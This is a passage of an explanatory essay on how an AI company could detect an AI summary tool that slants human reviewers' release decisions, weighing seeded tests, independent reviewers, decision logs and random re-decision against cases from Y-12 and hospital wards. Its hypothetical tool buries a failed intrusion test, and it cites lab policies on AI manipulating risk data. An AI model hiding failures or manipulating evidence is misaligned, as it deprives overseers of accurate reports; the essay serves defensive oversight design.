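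Another difference is that the manager has no equivalent of the trainees' scan. The experiment also tested a tool whose advice was mostly right, not one that consistently played down a particular kind of problem.

A tool can be accurate on average and still have such a slant. Suppose two reviewers work independently without AI, and each misses 10 of every 100 unsafe models, including one that both miss. The company then buys a tool that is excellent at detecting 95 of the 100 but understates the danger of the other 5, which all involve computer intrusion. Each reviewer now independently misses only 4% of the first 95, but the tool misleads both of them about the same 4 of the other 5. Each reviewer misses about 8 unsafe models instead of 10, so a company that measured only individual accuracy would conclude that the tool had helped. But both reviewers now miss about 4 of the same models instead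 of 1, and nearly all of those could help someone break into a computer network.

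## Controls designed for influence, and whether people keep to them

A tool that raises average accuracy can still lead two reviewers to approve the same unsafe models. To notice this, the AI company needs to know what its staff would have decided without the tool, or at least what the tool told them. Five controls supply some of that information. They differ greatly in how much staff time they take, and people tend to abandon checks they have no time for.

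Suppose the company makes 200 release decisions a year, each based on 4,000 pages of test results, and a qualified person needs two minutes to read a page. Reading everything would take about 133 hours per release, while reading only the 150 pages on tests that could stop a release would take five hours.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The reviewer starts with original material, such as a list of every test and its score produced by a conventional, non-AI program. They write a provisional decision with reasons, and the software locks it before showing the AI summary. The reviewer may still change the decision, but the record keeps both versions and the reason for the change.

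In some radiology departments, clinicians judge an image before they see the AI's recommendation. The EDPS says this delay can reduce automation bias. It suggests the same step for other non-urgent work, because comparing the two answers makes the bias easier to detect.

Bad advice can still sway people after the delay. The dermatology physicians and the participants in the budget exercise all gave their own answers first, but wrong or slanted advice still changed some of those answers. Recording a person's first judgement is therefore more useful for detecting influence than for preventing it.

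Reading a list of scores might take half an hour per release, or 100 hours a year for all 200. The step is worthless if the reviewer has no original material, because they would only be recording a guess. It also fails if the reviewer has already seen the summary, so the software has to withhold it.

### A second reviewer who works without the AI

Many organisations have a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must confirm an important decision. The EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person reviews the first person's decision, which allows time for reflection and makes it clear who is accountable. In the parallel version, both people assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so neither judgement can bias the other.

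To protect against a slanted tool, the company would need to use the parallel version and give each person different material. The reviewer could use the AI summary, while the manager would see only the original results. Each would record a decision before the software revealed the other's. If they disagreed, the company would hold the release while they went over the pages they disagreed about together.

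There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. The crew at Barksdale found the nuclear warheads by looking inside the missiles, but that is a single case. The large hospital study of double-checking included too few independent checks to measure their value.

Even without the AI, a reviewer still works for the same employer. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to reduce bias, and others used one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager who wants a launch to go ahead might likewise read a failed test generously, with or without an AI summary.

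Of the five controls, this one takes the most staff time. If the manager read everything, the company would need about 27,000 extra hours a year, the full-time work of about fifteen people. Reading only the 150 important pages would take 1,000 hours. Somebody would have to choose those pages without the AI tool's help, because otherwise the tool could still hide the failure by leaving it out.

### Seeded tests

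At airports, Threat Image Projection software adds realistic images of fake threats to X-rays of bags at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the software immediately shows whether they caught it. Real threats are rare, and the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when the system they monitor seldom fails obviously. It believes that the fake images keep screeners attentive, but it gives no detection rates to show how much they help.

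It cites better evidence for a related practice. Research has shown that people who encounter a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias afterwards.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes something similar for staff who review AI decisions. Its guidance, *Human review*, suggests organisations consider "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

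For the release review, a test coordinator would put an invented failing score into a copy of the results, run the AI tool on that copy and send the summary to the reviewer as usual. The tool passes if the failure appears prominently in the summary, and the reviewer passes if they act on it. The coordinator then reveals the test and makes sure nobody releases or holds back a model because of the invented score.

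It takes many tests to estimate how often one reviewer misses failures. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 seeded failures could plausibly miss up to 14% of failures, since someone with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The company would learn about the tool sooner, because it can run the tool on hundreds of altered files without a reviewer.

### A record of what the AI said and what the person changed

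For each decision, the company would save the version of the tool, the reviewer's question, the documents the tool received and its full answer. It would also save the reviewer's provisional and final decisions and record which original pages they opened. Software can collect most of this automatically, so the main extra work is the few minutes reviewers spend writing their reasons.

The ICO expects organisations to log each time a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also wants a record of what reviewers considered before they decided. This second record matters because if reviewers had to explain only their disagreements, agreeing with the tool would be less work.

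These records can easily mislead. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That could mean the system is good or that officers have stopped thinking. Suppose the AI company's tool gives wrong advice on 10 of 200 releases, and the reviewers agree with it 190 times, which is also 95%. They might have rejected all ten pieces of bad advice, or accepted all of them and rejected ten pieces of good advice.

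The company also shouldn't rely on reviewers to say whether the tool influenced them, because a record of what was on the screen is more reliable. Most people who used the slanted writing assistants denied being influenced, and a reviewer may use an AI tool to draft the reasons for a decision.

### Deciding a random sample again without the tool

After the decisions are final, a conventional program picks some of them at random. A different qualified person decides each one again from the original results, without using the AI tool or knowing the first decision. The company then compares the two sets of answers.

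If the tool buried a serious failure in 10 of the year's 200 releases, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 66% of the time. A sample of 40 would do so 90% of the time. At five hours per release, checking these samples would take 100 and 200 hours a year, much less than assigning a second reviewer to every release.

Re-decision can also reveal influence over open judgements, where nobody can prove which answer is right. Two people will sometimes disagree about the same results, but if the tool has no effect and the company draws both reviewers from the same pool, their disagreements should go in each direction about equally often. Suppose the company re-decides 60 releases and the answers differ on 15. In 12 of those, the person with the tool approved the release and the person without it would have held it back. If the tool made no difference, 12 or more of the 15 disagreements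 would go that way less than once in 50 times.

This comparison can't show which group judged better, and collecting the data would take three years at 20 re-decisions a year. The EDPS objects more generally that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred, and that errors in cases outside the sample can go unnoticed. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is lower.

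### The played-down test under each control

The table applies the five controls to the original example, in which the summary buried the failed intrusion test and both signatories missed it.

| Control | What would happen | Would anyone find the failure before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The reviewer sees the failing score in the printed list and provisionally decides to hold the release | Probably, if the list comes directly from the test results |
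| Second reviewer without the AI | The manager reads the intrusion results and refuses to sign | Very probably |
| Seeded tests | Earlier tests may have shown that the tool buries failures | Only if the fault is regular and the company has already acted on it |
| Decision record | The record shows that both people read the same summary and neither opened the results | Probably not, but an investigator could see afterwards what went wrong |
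| Random re-decision | A fresh reviewer finds the failure if the program picks this release | No, and with a 10% sample there is a 90% chance that nobody looks at it afterwards either |

The easiest way to expose this failure is therefore to show the reviewer a plain list of scores before the summary. Having a second person read the original results adds protection if the reviewer overlooks the relevant score or doesn't understand it.

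The list is less useful if the tool reports the failure accurately and then argues persuasively that it doesn't matter. The reviewer might provisionally hold the release, read the argument and change their mind. The two recorded decisions would then show that the argument made the difference, and someone it had not persuaded could examine it. Re-decision would show whether the tool's arguments regularly pushed people towards approval. Seeded tests would help little, because they need a case with a known answer.

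### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule much like a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those exceptions cover many of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

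Article 14(5) doesn't specify whether both people may rely on the same system. "Separately" suggests that each must make their own check, but two officers could look at the same suggested match on the same screen and both confirm it. The Act's explanatory text doesn't rule this out. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, says that automatic logs of the separate checks could be sufficient, and warns against unnecessary burdens or delays. A log would show that two people had pressed a button, but not that either had compared the faces carefully.

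The rule isn't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several of the Act's main obligations (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for this group of high-risk systems.

Article 14 requires providers of all high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to do this with an on-screen warning, although general warnings did little to protect people in the experiments on slanted assistants. The release review isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so neither requirement would apply to it.

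Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. The AI company would do well on a checklist because it had two competent signatories with the authority to refuse. A seeded test would give a regulator much better evidence of whether the signatories could detect a failure.

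### What AI companies require of themselves

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes how it approves the risk reports that support its release decisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, what they decide. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

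Two people decide, but the procedure doesn't require them to form their views separately or to read the test results behind the report. It also has no rule on whether they may use an AI summary.

The policy does recognise that AI could distort the evidence. It recommends that when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be capable of deception, developers should hold such analyses to very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated the data. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It applies once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress. It mainly concerns manipulation, but an ordinary tendency to reassure could also distort a risk report.

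Anthropic also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and, in some circumstances, with outside reviewers. This is a safeguard because some of those employees may know the tests well enough to notice an omission. Readers who know only what is in the report would add much less protection, like extra readers of the same AI summary.

Some of these decisions depend on judgement. In February 2026 the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage instead of relying only on those assessments. No list of scores could settle such a question, so it matters more whether the people deciding have formed their views independently.

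OpenAI separates advice from approval. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group bases its advice on reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If an AI tool slanted those reports, it could mislead all three bodies in the same way. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these rules may change.

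The companies' plans for preventing theft are more like traditional insider-threat controls. In 2024 Anthropic planned to set up an insider-threat program, require several people to approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and use fake weights as bait for intruders. Fake weights are a kind of seeded test that catches people who take something they shouldn't, but they wouldn't reveal a reviewer who had believed a bad summary.

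### Ignored alarms and leaked tests at Y-12

A well-designed control can fail if people stop following it. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences there and set off several alarms. Nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had been hammering on the storage building's wall and pouring blood on it for some time.

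Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The cameras that guards needed to see what had set off an alarm had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of investigating them. Even the heavily armed guards inside the building assumed that the hammering was construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

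The AI company could create the same problem by adding a warning to every summary. If 99 of 100 warnings concern nothing important, reviewers will learn to dismiss them and may dismiss the hundredth too. Seeded failures are also false alarms in a sense, so the company should use them sparingly. It should also require reviewers to treat each one as real until the coordinator reveals it. Otherwise, they might dismiss a real failure as another test.

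An earlier case at Y-12 showed how people can defeat a test. Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the site, could be paid more or less depending on how its guards performed in mock attacks. Until 2003 it received "outstanding" scores and a total of $2.2 million in bonuses. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the company had been cheating for many years. Its managers had told security officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. They also replaced less prepared guards with better ones. Several participants said that the defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded whether anyone had shot them.

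The AI company could repeat this mistake if it paid managers according to how many seeded failures their teams caught. A manager would then have a reason to find out which releases contained tests and warn the reviewers. Someone outside the release team should choose the tests, keep the dates secret and have nothing to gain from a high score. Even then, as Bunn and Sagan acknowledge, realistic testing of insider protections is very difficult, because a test that staff know about doesn't measure how they normally behave.

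### How a second signature becomes a formality

People can also abandon a check without intending to cheat. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024), one researcher spent 230 hours watching staff and families on three children's wards in northern England. The team also interviewed 19 people, mostly staff.

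The wards required two nurses to check most medicines independently, but nurses rarely did so. They relied instead on primed checks, as nurses did in the larger hospital study, and these still produced the two required signatures. Sutherland and colleagues call the process "performative at best".

The nurses' reasons were practical. They had too few people and too little time, and the rooms for preparing medicines were often too small for two people to work in. Some nurses considered a second check pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One said that if a dose had been right on Wednesday, it was still right today. The rules could seem arbitrary, since a nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone but needed a second nurse if it had a spacer attached.

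A nurse responsible for medication safety said that the hospital had asked its children's service whether it wanted to drop the second check for medicines taken by mouth. The service chose to keep it, but staff rarely followed the rule as written. Anyone who looked only at the signatures would have overestimated how well the children were protected.

The study can't show how many errors this caused, and three wards may not represent hospitals in general. But the release manager would face similar pressures. If the company demanded 133 hours of reading before a Friday launch, the manager would probably glance at the summary, ask the reviewer whether everything was fine, and sign. The manager would be much more likely to complete a five-hour check, as long as the company set aside the time. The ICO likewise expects employers to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

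### The costs and legal limits of monitoring staff

Recording first judgements and changes of mind gives the company a detailed account of how each reviewer thinks. The company could use it to find slant in the tool, but also to rank reviewers or build a case against one of them. Reviewers who feared this might consult a chatbot on a personal phone before writing their supposedly independent judgement. The record would then make it look as if they had reached the tool's conclusion on their own, which would be worse than having no record.

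It is hard to know how often people would conceal their use of AI. The *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment suggests that people rely on AI less when others can see them using it, but it doesn't show that they would hide their use.

One hospital introduced barcode scanners on its children's wards to confirm that each child received the right medicine. Sutherland and colleagues found that nurses often bypassed the scanners and signed by hand, and that some staff thought managers wanted the scanners mainly for the data. But the researchers also found faulty printers, unreadable labels and too few working computers, so nurses had good reasons to avoid the scanners even if they didn't mind the monitoring.

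European and British data protection law also limits how employers monitor staff. An employer needs a lawful basis for collecting information about its staff, must tell them what it collects and may not collect more than it needs. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance. US agencies that have staff with clearances sign monitoring agreements can more easily show that they gave such a warning.

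The AI company could probably justify saving its own tool's output about a release, since that is a record of the company's decision. Recording everything a reviewer types all day would be harder to justify. The company could tell reviewers that it runs seeded tests, but not when.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. In the EU, an employer using AI to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour may have to provide human oversight of that system too, because such systems are on the AI Act's high-risk list.

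A company can reduce the harm to trust by separating the records from discipline. It could let the team that checks the AI tool see decisions without names, and give managers access to an individual's records only when there is evidence of misconduct. The EDPS argues that people can overrule a system freely only if they don't fear the consequences. The same probably applies to admitting that a summary changed their mind.

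### Keeping heavy checks for grave decisions

Because checks take time and reduce goodwill, a company might keep the most demanding ones for a few decisions that could do serious harm. Bunn and Sagan offer some support for this. They say employees typically don't comply with rules they consider senseless, and may come to see security as somebody else's problem. They quote one security expert's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, absurd, ineffective or harmful. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the nurses' attitude to checking the same dose repeatedly.

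The main difficulty is deciding which releases need the heavy checks. If the AI tool sorts releases into major and minor, a slanted tool could label a dangerous model as a routine update, and it would escape those checks. A manager with a deadline would be tempted to do the same. The company should therefore sort releases by facts fixed before the tests begin, such as whether the model is new or can use other computers, and let anyone involved move a release up to the stricter group but not down.

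A second objection is that small decisions can add up. A slanted tool that slightly weakens the safeguards in each of 50 minor releases could do as much damage as one bad major release. Random re-decision helps because it gives every minor release some chance of a full check.

Suppose 20 of the company's 200 annual releases are major. A second reviewer working without the AI would spend five hours on each, or 100 hours. Re-deciding a random 18 of the 180 minor releases would take another 90 hours. The company would spend 190 hours a year instead of the 1,000 needed to give every release a second reviewer, and the manager would be more likely to read the results properly each time. However, each minor release would have a 90% chance of not being re-examined.
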